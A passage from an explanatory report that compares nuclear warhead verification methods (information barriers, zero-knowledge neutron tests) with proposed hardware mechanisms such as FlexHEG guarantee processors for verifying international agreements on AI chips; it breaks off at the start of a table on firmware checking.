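The exercise still exposed several weaknesses. Norwegian staff were supposed to take all the measurements, but a misunderstanding let the British inspectors take them instead, and at times the hosts left them alone with the containers. As a result, Torland lost control of one of its main protections. The players only pretended to authenticate the equipment because doing it properly was too difficult. Cliff and colleagues thought that the hosts' openness had contributed to the inspectors' confidence, but a rival could not count on such openness.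 They also pointed out that the design did not protect the connection between the detector and the barrier, so someone could copy or change the detector's unfiltered data before the barrier processed them.

In December 2010, Britain played a more guarded host at a site of its Atomic Weapons Establishment. The host supplied and operated the equipment but accepted random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to the UK Government (2012). It withheld building plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. Because the inspectors knew so little about the room and the container, the agreed procedures for checking equipment were of little use to them. They could not tell whether the host might fake a measurement, and they left without a workable plan for using the detector.

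In 2012 the partners tested the instrument on real plutonium, in samples of hundreds of grams, at Dounreay in Scotland, and afterwards changed the analysis to make it more accurate. They also wrote two versions of the software to learn which was easier to authenticate, one in the high-level language Ada and one in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) still describes the result as a research tool and says real inspections are likely to be challenging.

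### Fewer numbers and older chips

Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, built the Trusted Radiation Identification System to identify warheads and their parts. It sorts an object's gamma rays into just 16 energy ranges and compares the counts with a stored template. It was developed from a system that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in their containers. The system's use at Pantex shows that a few numbers can be enough to identify an object, but it is weaker evidence that rivals would trust such an instrument, because the plant is checking American weapons for the United States.

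Sandia's system stores the template electronically and signs it as a single block, so the inspector can never see any part of it. Princeton researchers have tried to make the template and the electronics easier to check. For *Information barrier experimental* (2018), Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser built an open-source instrument because laboratories had rarely published their designs in detail. A later version uses the 6502, a processor from the 1970s.

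Glaser and colleagues added a punched card to this version. The card records the expected counts in 12 energy bins as a pattern of holes. Before the first inspection, the instrument reads the card and displays its hash, and both sides confirm that a warhead they accept as genuine matches the card. At later inspections, the inspector checks that the hash is the same, which shows that the host has not changed the card. The host also punches extra random data into the card so that the inspector cannot find the secret counts by testing likely values against the hash. If the host agrees to reveal one bin, it can cover the card with a mask that has a small window over that bin.

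The instrument collects 262,144 counts, which takes two to three minutes, and calculates how far they differ from the template:

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Nᵢ is the measured count in each bin and Tᵢ is the count on the card. With a limit of 30, the instrument would wrongly reject a genuine object about once in 1,000 measurements. The team measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, and it passed every time. This tested repeatability on one object, and real warheads of the same type would vary more. The old processor makes inspection easier, but the inspector still has to authenticate the processor, its software and the detector.

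Sandia has also experimented with moving more of the information barrier into software. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* describes a prototype that encrypts measurements of a mock weapon so that inspectors can analyse them later, wherever they choose, without seeing the secret data. This reduces the need for special barrier hardware, but the inspector still needs to know that the original measurements were real.

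### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Princeton researchers applied this idea from cryptography to warheads so that the instrument would never record the secret. INMM illustrates the method with two cups that the host says hold the same secret number of marbles, up to 100. The host puts enough marbles in each of two buckets that adding a cup's marbles should bring the total to 100. The inspector decides which cup to pour into which bucket and then counts. If the host is honest, the inspector finds 100 in both buckets and doesn't learn how many marbles the cups held.

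The warhead version uses a beam of neutrons and detectors filled with gel. A neutron can turn a tiny droplet in the gel into a visible bubble, so the detector needs no electronics and keeps its count until someone reads it. For example, a detector might count 5,000 neutrons with nothing in the beam and 3,200 with a genuine warhead in the way. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads that detector with 1,800 counts by exposing it to neutrons. Measuring the warhead adds 3,200, which brings the total to 5,000. Detectors behind thicker or thinner parts of the warhead get different preloads, so they should all finish at 5,000.

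The totals vary randomly. For counts like these, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 71 for 5,000, so about 95% of genuine readings should fall between 4,860 and 5,140. The inspector must not be able to work out the secret from this variation either. If the preload were always exactly 1,800, all the variation would come from the other 3,200 counts, and the standard deviation would be about 57. After many measurements, an inspector could use that figure to calculate the 3,200. The host therefore produces the preload with a neutron source too, so that it also varies randomly and the combined reading varies exactly as a single count averaging 5,000 would.

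If the host presents a fake that lets 3,500 neutrons through, it could prepare a detector with only 1,500 counts to hide the difference. But the inspector also has a genuine reference warhead and decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object.

| Object | Preload | Added by the measurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead with its own preload | 1,800 | 3,200 | 5,000 |
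| Fake with its own preload | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Fake with the genuine warhead's preload | 1,800 | 3,500 | 5,300 |
| Genuine warhead with the fake's preload | 1,500 | 3,200 | 4,700 |

The inspector has a 50% chance of choosing the matching pairs, which would let the host escape. The other choice gives totals of 5,300 and 4,700, each more than four standard deviations from 5,000. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of catching the host is about 97%.

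With more objects, the host is less likely to guess the pairing. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, considered a host that presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference warhead. There is a one-in-ten chance that every preload goes with the right object. If the test also misses 10% of wrong pairings, the host escapes detection 19% of the time, and repeating the test reduces this chance.

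The researchers tested the method with a fast-neutron beam, seven bubble detectors and patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Each detector was meant to finish with about 1,200 bubbles, added up over ten exposures. The matching object gave the expected flat result. The test clearly exposed three fakes: one with the pattern reversed, one with a steel cube added and one with a steel cube removed. The fourth fake, with aluminium in place of one steel cube, was less obvious. A genuine object would look that different about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers recommended a stricter limit or more tests.

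If the host neither cheats nor makes a mistake, the readings reveal nothing about the design, so the inspector can examine the detectors afterwards. Otherwise, the difference between the objects appears in the readings and may reveal part of the design. This discourages cheating, but it also means that accidentally mixing up two sets of detectors could expose a secret.

Peter Marleau of Sandia criticised the method for giving the host too much control, since the inspector cannot watch the preloading. *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements (2017)* describes his alternative, CONFIDANTE, which compares two objects directly. They sit on opposite sides of a rotating cylinder whose two halves have inverse patterns of openings. If the objects are identical, their signals cancel and a detector inside the cylinder records a steady rate. The inspector can watch this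 live and perhaps run the measurement. In a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the signals from two identical pieces of plutonium dioxide cancelled, while those from two different objects did not. Poor alignment could reveal an object's outline, so Marleau suggested reducing the data to a single number.

Another approach puts a secret filter in the beam with the warhead, so that the inspector sees only their combined effect. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment showing that this method could detect differences in shape and isotopes. All of these comparisons still need a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real.

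### What treaties have actually used

No treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test to verify a warhead. Governments have used simpler methods where they could count something visible or measure material that was not secret.

| Method | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Counting missiles, submarines and bombers | US-Russian arms treaties |
| Ordinary radiation measurements of non-secret nuclear material | IAEA inspections |
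| Monitoring the dilution of Russian weapons uranium into reactor fuel | US-Russian purchase agreement, 1993–2013 |
| Information barriers that test attributes | Demonstrations at Los Alamos and Sarov, and UK-Norway exercises |
| Template matching | American checks on American weapons, and tests |
| Random selection of equipment | Prototype development and exercises |
| Host hardware with inspector firmware | Design concept |
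| Punched-card template and 1970s processor | Laboratory measurements of plutonium |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Laboratory experiments |

The lack of a treaty for using information barriers is only part of the reason. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers 15 years of work by two close allies on tools for possible future agreements. Yet as of 2020, Glaser and colleagues knew of no information barrier that anyone had successfully authenticated. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues at Sandia also say the central problem is building one that an inspector can authenticate.

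The United States and Russia came closest to using attribute measurements at Mayak, a Russian storage site for plutonium from weapons, where they planned to use the measurements to confirm that the material had come from warheads. Russia then decided to store only plutonium it had already converted into unclassified forms, so the two countries never carried out the checks. Conversion protected Russia's designs without an information barrier, but it left no way to verify that the plutonium had come from warheads.

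## Which parts of the warhead method fit AI chips?

Researchers who want agreements on AI often cite nuclear arms control as evidence that rivals can check on each other. Most of the successes they cite involved counting weapons or weighing nuclear material, and none used an information barrier.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes the boldest claim, arguing that with certain preparations, the known difficulties of checking rules on AI chips would shrink to ones that states have already managed in the nuclear case. These preparations include first developing secure and private ways to check chips. Baker reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Russian missile treaties and bans on nuclear tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system of each kind. But inspectors in these systems mostly used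 simple methods, such as counting missiles, measuring them with tape measures, and tipping cans of nuclear material to test their weight. This record is good evidence that inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, but weaker evidence that two rivals could trust one device that handles secrets.

Three other reports use the nuclear comparison more narrowly:

- Harack and colleagues draw on the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Work on the treaty's checking equipment began years before the signing, and they think early work on AI verification could likewise make an agreement possible. They also admit that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute.
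- Baker and colleagues, whose lead author also wrote the 2023 study, adapted a framework from the IAEA. It separates checking what a state has declared from looking for what it has hidden.
- Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite arms control mainly as a precedent for verification helping to bring about agreements. Their central argument is that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that is not ready.

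A state can more easily give inspectors access to a data centre than to a warhead, because looking inside a warhead would reveal the secret the state is protecting. Harack and colleagues point out that someone walking through a data centre would see the building's layout, the equipment and the cabling, which are roughly what an inspector wants to see.

### The two cases side by side

| Element | Warhead | AI chip |
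|---|---|---|
| Secret object | The weapon's design | Models, data and code, which change constantly |
| Instrument | A detector and a simple processor next to the container | Functions inside the chip, or a separate device attached to it |
| Agreed answer | A green or red light | A pass or fail on declared work, or a total of computation used |
| Who supplies the parts | Host and inspector, under a joint procedure | Commercial chip companies, though the two sides could supply separate devices |
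| How often the check runs | For a few minutes per warhead | For as long as the chip is in use |

In the AI case, the inspector may also have secrets. An inspector might use test questions to find out whether a model is dangerous, and a host that knew the questions could train the model to pass. The instrument would then have to protect each side's secrets from the other, whereas a warhead instrument protects only the host's.

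### What carries over

Two governments can settle most of what an instrument will do before anyone builds it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an instrument that sends neutrons through an object and times their arrival at a detector. Slower neutrons arrive later, and each uranium isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so a full record of arrival times would reveal a lot about a weapon. The instrument's circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. Negotiators would choose the windows during the treaty talks. Technicians would set them with dials and disconnect all digital equipment before the inspection.

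In a test with two windows, the instrument distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents the inspector from reconstructing the object from the counts. For AI chips, the equivalent of choosing the windows is for both sides to read a test program before it runs and agree on what it may report.

Dividing the supply of equipment between the parties also has a precedent in the START I missile treaty. The host provided some of the inspectors' equipment and examined the rest, and the inspectors could test it against known standards. Baker and colleagues propose a similar division for a small group of computers that would analyse a host's declarations. The inspector would supply and secure the machines, while the host would control the building's exits and every outgoing message. The AI chips themselves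 are harder to divide this way because one company designs each of them as a single product.

Random selection works well for simple devices. The host could scan every monitoring device that arrives and take apart a random few. It works less well for advanced chips because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody knows how to prove that two of them are identical. The host would therefore learn little about the other chips by taking one apart.

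The warhead method's small, fixed output carries over best to AI chips, because a pass or fail result is equally small whether the secret is a warhead or a model. Harack and colleagues suggest that people judging secret material inside a sealed facility could send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside.

### Simple instruments and complex chips

The circuit that Kowitt and colleagues built has about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre across. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal that could reveal a secret. An inspector can X-ray the parts, test them on a bench or cut them open. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image such a chip without destroying it.

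Because of this difference, the analogy fails for any plan in which each side trusts the AI chip on the basis of inspecting it. The analogy can still hold for a separate device that monitors the chip, because that device can be much simpler than the chip, just as a neutron detector can be much simpler than the warhead it measures. The device could use an older type of processor with features large enough to image.

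A circuit of 500 parts can count pulses, and something similar could perhaps measure a chip's power use, but computing hashes of the data passing between chips or signing a report takes a digital processor. Harack and colleagues warn that relatively unskilled attackers may be able to alter simple chips made with older methods, so a device that is easy to inspect may need a stronger enclosure. Even for the 500-part circuit, Kowitt and colleagues have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply or the cables, and they accept that someone could still substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping.

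### Measuring once and watching continuously

A seal on a warhead's container can preserve the result of a measurement for years because the object inside remains a warhead, but a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work in moments. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts chips with uranium, whose enrichment level inspectors can measure. Inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace of which computations the chips had run, so the paper calls for real-time monitoring.

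Nuclear inspectors have monitored some things continuously too. Baker describes how the United States and the Soviet Union each posted 30 people outside missile factories on the other's territory to check everything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. The IAEA leaves cameras and radiation detectors running where people cannot safely stay. These methods would work for checking that nobody removes a chip or opens its enclosure, but they would not show what the chip computes.

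Hardware has to record the computation itself continuously, but an inspector can check the record occasionally, so a design could separate the recorder from the analysis. Harack and colleagues propose hardware that sends the inspector hashes of a chip's data as the chip runs. If the host later reveals some of that data in a facility that both sides control, the inspector can check it against the hashes.

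Continuous operation still makes leaks harder to prevent. Suppose a rigged device reports one pass or fail a minute and encodes a secret in the results. It could send a 256-bit encryption key in just over four hours, although even 100,000 such devices would need about 30 years to send a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each. The host has a good defence, because it expects a pass every time and would notice the roughly 128 false failures needed to send the key. It would also have to fix the timing of each result, as the designers of warhead instruments do, so that the secret could not be encoded in delays instead.

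### Computations without a template

An inspector can compare a warhead with a genuine one of the same type. Permitted computation has no such reference, because the same chips can run any number of lawful programs, and a forbidden program may differ from a lawful one only in its data or size.

The inspector can make a new reference for each job instead. The host declares what it ran, and the inspector repeats randomly chosen parts on trusted computers and checks whether the results match. Baker and colleagues warn that the match may be only approximate, and that a host might be able to fake results it never computed, so the inspector would need further tests. Repeating a declared job also cannot rule out that the host ran other jobs it didn't declare.

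Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting" to fill that gap. The inspector adds up the chip-hours used for verified work and checks whether the rest would be enough for a violation. This resembles an attribute test for a minimum mass of plutonium, because it checks a total. Its weakness is the margin of error. If 100,000 chips run for 90 days and the inspector cannot account for 5% of their time, that is equivalent to 5,000 chips running for all 90 days. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale AI development, so a 5% error could hide the activity the agreement is meant to control.

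States can also make permitted work look different from forbidden work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Hickey's argument that this is a lesson of the INF Treaty, and START I required different types of missile to have features by which inspectors could tell them apart. Scher and Thiergart give an example for data centres, in which a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow link would be enough to send text to users, but not for the group to take an efficient part in a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

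Because there is no template, states cannot use template matching as a general method, but they can still use attribute tests and physical limits on what a group of chips can do.

### Instruments inside the object

A warhead instrument is separate from the weapon, so each side can examine the instrument without access to the weapon's secrets. An on-chip mechanism is part of the AI chip it checks. The same designer makes both, and the host's secrets pass through that chip.

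Baker and colleagues think hardware security problems are most severe for this arrangement. Chip companies compete on speed, and better security may slow a chip down or delay its release. A flaw that software cannot fix may require replacing the whole chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An inspector who found a fault in a warhead instrument would need to replace only the instrument.

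An important advantage of on-chip mechanisms is that they can observe the code and data directly. A separate device has to infer what the chip is doing from its power use or the messages it exchanges, which makes errors more likely. Baker and colleagues estimate that accurate monitoring might take one device for every chip, or millions in total. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

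This difference weakens the warhead comparison for on-chip mechanisms more than the other three do. The warhead method depends on being able to build, swap and dismantle the instrument separately from the object, and nobody can do that with a function inside a finished chip. The method could still work for a guarantee processor or a sensor in a separate package. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version of such a processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that some separate devices might take only months, while new on-chip functions would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. The same group would still use the security features that chips already have, ideally alongside separate hardware so that a flaw in one would not disable both.

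### Whether AI has anything objective to measure

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model for limiting military AI, but Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI lacks the physical measurements that nuclear verification relies on. Their example is two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The INF Treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by detecting neutrons from their warheads. Trained experts on either side could check such a measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

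Supporters of chip-level mechanisms can reply that computation is physical even if a model is not. Chips occupy space, draw power and take time to finish a job. An inspector can count them, and a meter can record their electricity use. A rule that limits the amount of computation can therefore rely on physical measurements.

However, the measurements are less informative than the neutron test. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to find than uranium. According to Harack and colleagues, detailed power readings do not yet reliably show what kind of work a data centre is doing, even when nobody is trying to disguise it.

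The reply also answers only part of the objection. Fujimoto and Benz are concerned with what a model might do, which inspectors cannot determine from the number of chips or their power use. Baker and colleagues accept that proving a model used less than a certain amount of computation does not prove it is safe. Developers also need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, so even a perfectly enforced fixed limit would allow more capable models over time.

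## What would a chip designed for both sides contain?

Nuclear inspection methods work better on a small device that monitors an AI chip than on the chip itself. The most developed design of this kind for use between states is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would seal one or more AI chips in an enclosure with a separate guarantee processor that is simple enough for both sides to audit. This processor would check the chips' work locally and sign a short statement about it, for example that training a model had used less than an agreed amount of computation.

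David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, devised the concept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described it in detail in *Interim Report* (2024), and ARIA, a British government research agency, then commissioned a three-part study. The study's overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), presents the device as a substitute for a neutral inspector. In theory, rivals could let an outside body examine their AI work and report only whether they had kept the rules, but a body that all the major powers trusted enough to do this would be extremely hard to find.

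*flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) divides control of the chip between its owner and the authority that sets the rules. The owner must be able to rely on the chip not to expose or corrupt data, whatever firmware anyone installs later. The authority must be able to stop forbidden computations regardless of what the owner does, but only under published policies, so that nobody has a secret way to shut down the owner's work.

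### The guarantee processor

A host could mislead a device that only measured the AI chip from outside, for example by tampering with the wire that carries a power reading. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the study's technical volume, therefore propose an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through when entering or leaving the AI chip. The guarantee processor could read this traffic and, if the two sides wanted, stop it. It would also control the encryption keys for links between enclosures, so it could identify which chips were working together and keep unapproved ones out. With these controls, neither side would need to trust the AI chip's internal design as much.

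The guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the operations the AI chip's owner declared and compare the answers, because traffic alone does not prove that the chip performed them. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to match the computing capacity of one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a per cent of that chip's total. It would also need to read the AI chip's memory, and a skilled host might falsify those readings if they passed through other components.

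The declarations would form a log of every operation and transfer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then add a gigabyte a second, so the guarantee processors would have to share the analysis. Engineers still have to work out how to determine automatically from such a log whether, say, a model's training included reinforcement learning.

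A chip cannot enforce some rules because they concern what people do with a computation's result. A model that searches a computer system for weaknesses performs the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

### The enclosure and the keys

The enclosure protects the guarantee processor, the AI chip and its memory from tampering by a host with drills, probes and plenty of time. In one version, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and cutting it changes its electrical resistance. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature. A battery would keep the sensors working after the host switched off the power.

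If the sensors detected an intrusion, a circuit would wipe the secret keys, including the one that signs statements to the inspector. This circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. After a wipe, the host might still have a working AI chip but could no longer prove anything about its use. Another option is to derive the key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure wall, so that drilling through the wall destroys the key. That needs no battery, but measuring the wall might take seconds, which would be too slow to stop some attacks.

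A stricter version would also destroy the AI chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, or the designers could build in thousands of antifuses, tiny connections that permanently disable the chip when they close. Capacitors could be added to existing chips, but antifuses have to be part of the original design.

Sealing a working AI chip is difficult because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry away without leaving an opening for tools. Chips also break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stoppages to hardware faults. Technicians cannot simply open a sealed enclosure to replace failed chips. A large enclosure could hold spares, but anyone who broke into it would reach many chips at once.

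Similar enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

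### Counting each operation once

Petrie and Aarne work through one check in detail, a count of the arithmetic operations that went into a model trained on many chips. A single running total would count some operations twice whenever data travelled back and forth between chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns it with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

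To avoid this, each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, and its interlock starts a new session with the count at zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log.
3. The receiving interlock adds any chips that its own log lacks. For chips already there, it keeps the higher count.
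4. The sum of the entries is the total for the result.

| Event | A's log | B's log | Total behind the newest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | B 0 | 2,000 |
| A sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result back | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,500 |

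Keeping the higher count works because a chip's count only rises during a session, so the higher figure includes everything in the lower one. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange.

A host could still try to get around a limit on operations by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as "training data". To prevent this, the interlock would record a hash of everything that entered from outside. An auditor could later confirm that the data were genuine, or the rules could require a delay before anyone used them. If chips stopped each job at 10²⁶ operations and outside data had to wait three months, a host that wanted to reach 10²⁷ would have to run ten jobs in sequence, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take at least 30 months.

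The total is only as accurate as each chip's own count. The interlock might base that count on the chip's built-in counters, the code it runs or its power use. A host that falsified the count before it was logged would not need to alter the log. The method can also miss work that leads to no message, such as failed attempts to generate training data.

### When the owner is a state

Petrie and Aarne assume that, under a treaty that relies on verification alone, a host that cheats will want to do so in secret, since a state willing to break the treaty openly would have no reason to fool the device. The host owns the building and could put hundreds of specialists to work on the chips. It may also have helped design them. Its engineers could, for example, steer the enclosure towards a design vulnerable to one kind of laser, a weakness the other side's reviewers might never notice.

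The inspector's side could plant weaknesses too. A corrupted guarantee processor could introduce unpredictable errors into a rival's AI work, a danger Petrie and Aarne compare to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

They want the expense and risk of cheating to outweigh the benefit, with inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers raising the chance of being caught. They do not expect any device to withstand every attack. Deterring a large hidden training run is easier than deterring the theft of a protected model, which might take only one compromised device.

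If the chips enforce the treaty themselves, the designers also have to plan for a host state that breaks it openly. Such a state could assign thousands of experts to find a flaw and then exploit it on every chip it owned. Seals that show tampering would not stop it, so the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could bypass the guarantee processor.

### Built in, added later or placed under the memory

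Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip gives the best security, because signals that never leave the chip are much harder to alter. But it needs the chipmaker's help and cannot protect chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. This approach also makes both sides depend on the manufacturer, which Baker and colleagues warn one side may not trust.

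A retrofitted version would reach existing chips sooner. Petrie and Aarne prefer to do this by replacing the network card, which connects AI chips to the rest of the cluster. Other companies can make these cards, and Amazon already uses its own to keep its cloud customers' work separate. But a host could more easily disconnect the card from the AI chip, so the enclosure would have to protect both. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the chips also exchange data over faster links that bypass the card. The card would miss that traffic unless it could read the chips' memory reliably.

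In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes a third location, beneath the stacks of high-speed memory in the AI chip's package. An open-source chiplet (a small piece of silicon) placed there could observe memory traffic directly, take snapshots and repeat random samples of the work, so nobody would have to trust memory readings that had passed through other components. All leading AI chips use this kind of memory, so one design might suit several manufacturers. But they would have to install the chiplet when they assembled the chip, and it would have to keep up with about 3,000 gigabytes a second on an H100, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network.

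### Reporting or enforcing

A FlexHEG used only for verification signs statements and never stops a computation. If a state breaks the rules or stops providing statements, the others respond by ordinary political means. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work themselves and accept new rules only when enough participating states have signed them.

Dalrymple originally envisioned chips that enforced a ruleset on their own, without any authority needing to know who owned the chips or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded in 2025 that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. It would need almost flawless software, an almost unbreakable enclosure and rules precise enough for a chip to apply. It would also need a permanent layer of firmware that could recognise and reject any future rule that amounted to a backdoor.

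| | Verification only | Ruleset |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Has to show tampering | Has to disable the chip before the host can bypass the rules |
| Updates | The host can decline them | The chip stops if it goes too long without one, perhaps three months |
| A state wants to leave | It can stop reporting at once | It has to defeat its chips' protection or make new chips |
| One state secretly defeats the mechanism | The others can leave when they find out | The others remain bound until they can defeat it too |

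The last row accounts for most of the extra trust that a ruleset requires. In *Part III*, the volume on international security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a state that finds a way to free all its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign any change to them. Its rivals' chips would still be bound by the old limits. A host that accepts a ruleset must therefore believe that its own engineers would find any serious flaw at least as soon as its rival's engineers would.

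Rulesets have an advantage when a short violation could do great harm. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue that chips should prevent violations because punishment after a catastrophe would come too late. Ammann also worked on the FlexHEG overview. Aarne and Petrie agree that prevention would be worth more if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, but in 2025 they did not find such a rapid gain plausible.

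Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to ask whether either side would gain by breaking an agreement. Suppose that keeping the present balance of power is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5 and losing it is worth 0. A state with a 75% chance of winning if it broke the agreement first could expect 1.125, so it would break it. If the race also carried a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −1, the expected value would fall to about 0.91, and the state would do better to stay in the agreement. They conclude that verification is likely to be more stable than a ruleset, because rivals can respond quickly and the first state to leave gains less of a lead. The result depends heavily on what each government believes about its chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe.

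### Cost, time and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne propose a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its main parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. If the result fitted easily into existing data centres, deployment could begin within two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for new AI chips.

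FlexHEGs were meant to be ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That schedule was ambitious. IFP, an American think tank, later published a plan by one of the FlexHEG authors for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions. If the programme began in December 2026, the prototype would be ready at the end of 2029, and industry would then have to develop it into a product.

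The one FlexHEG prototype that existed by April 2025 took detailed measurements of power use from outside the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne mention it but report no test results. Such a device could help check a host's account of its work, but it would not test the interlock, the part that reads and blocks traffic.

Outside reviewers have judged the design promising but unfinished. In April 2026, Ansari compared several ways to meter computation and favoured enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. Because these processors still need research, Ansari proposed using existing chip counters as a stopgap for domestic rules. O’Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, list protection against state attackers as an open challenge.

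### A single flaw, slower chips and abuse of power

Because every FlexHEG might share one standard design, a single flaw could affect all of them. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one built by each of two rival blocs to the same specification. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be of little use, though an error in the shared specification would affect both. Duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. It would also let either bloc stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. A majority vote among three processors would prevent that, but the blocs would have to agree on who supplied the third.

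Encryption could also slow the chips down. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 11% of its computing power, compared with 3% for the fast links between neighbouring chips and 0.5% for the route to the wider network. Dedicated circuits could take over this work. The guarantee processors could instead authenticate a random sample of messages, but this would leave the data readable and might let some altered messages through. Petrie and Aarne think that developers would accept an overhead of roughly 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it. Someone would have to build and test a complete FlexHEG to find out whether it meets those limits.

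The most serious objection is that whoever captured the power to change the rules could decide who may use advanced AI. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this danger and propose several limits. FlexHEGs that enforce rules would go only into specialised AI chips, never into personal devices, and several states would have to consent to any change in the rules. Small clusters and certain approved programs could always be allowed to run. They add that governments convinced that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that FlexHEGs could make it less intrusive.

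These limits protect states from one another better than they protect citizens. Requiring several governments to agree does not help people whom all those governments want to restrict. A permanent right to run some programs is a stronger safeguard, but if someone found a flaw in it, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation. Verification alone gives no one a new power to stop chips, and Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip's owner could refuse an improper request for information. That would help a state facing a foreign inspector, but a company might be unable to refuse if its own government made reporting compulsory.

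## What does publishing the firmware prove?

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source, so that each side can search it for hidden functions. They think this is realistic because the processor, unlike an AI chip, could be small and contain no trade secrets. But a chip runs a binary, the string of ones and zeros that a compiler produces from the published source code. A suspicious host therefore has to check each step from the agreed specification to the source code, then to the binary, to the firmware loaded on a particular chip, and finally to what the chip's circuits do with it.

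| Step | How to check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
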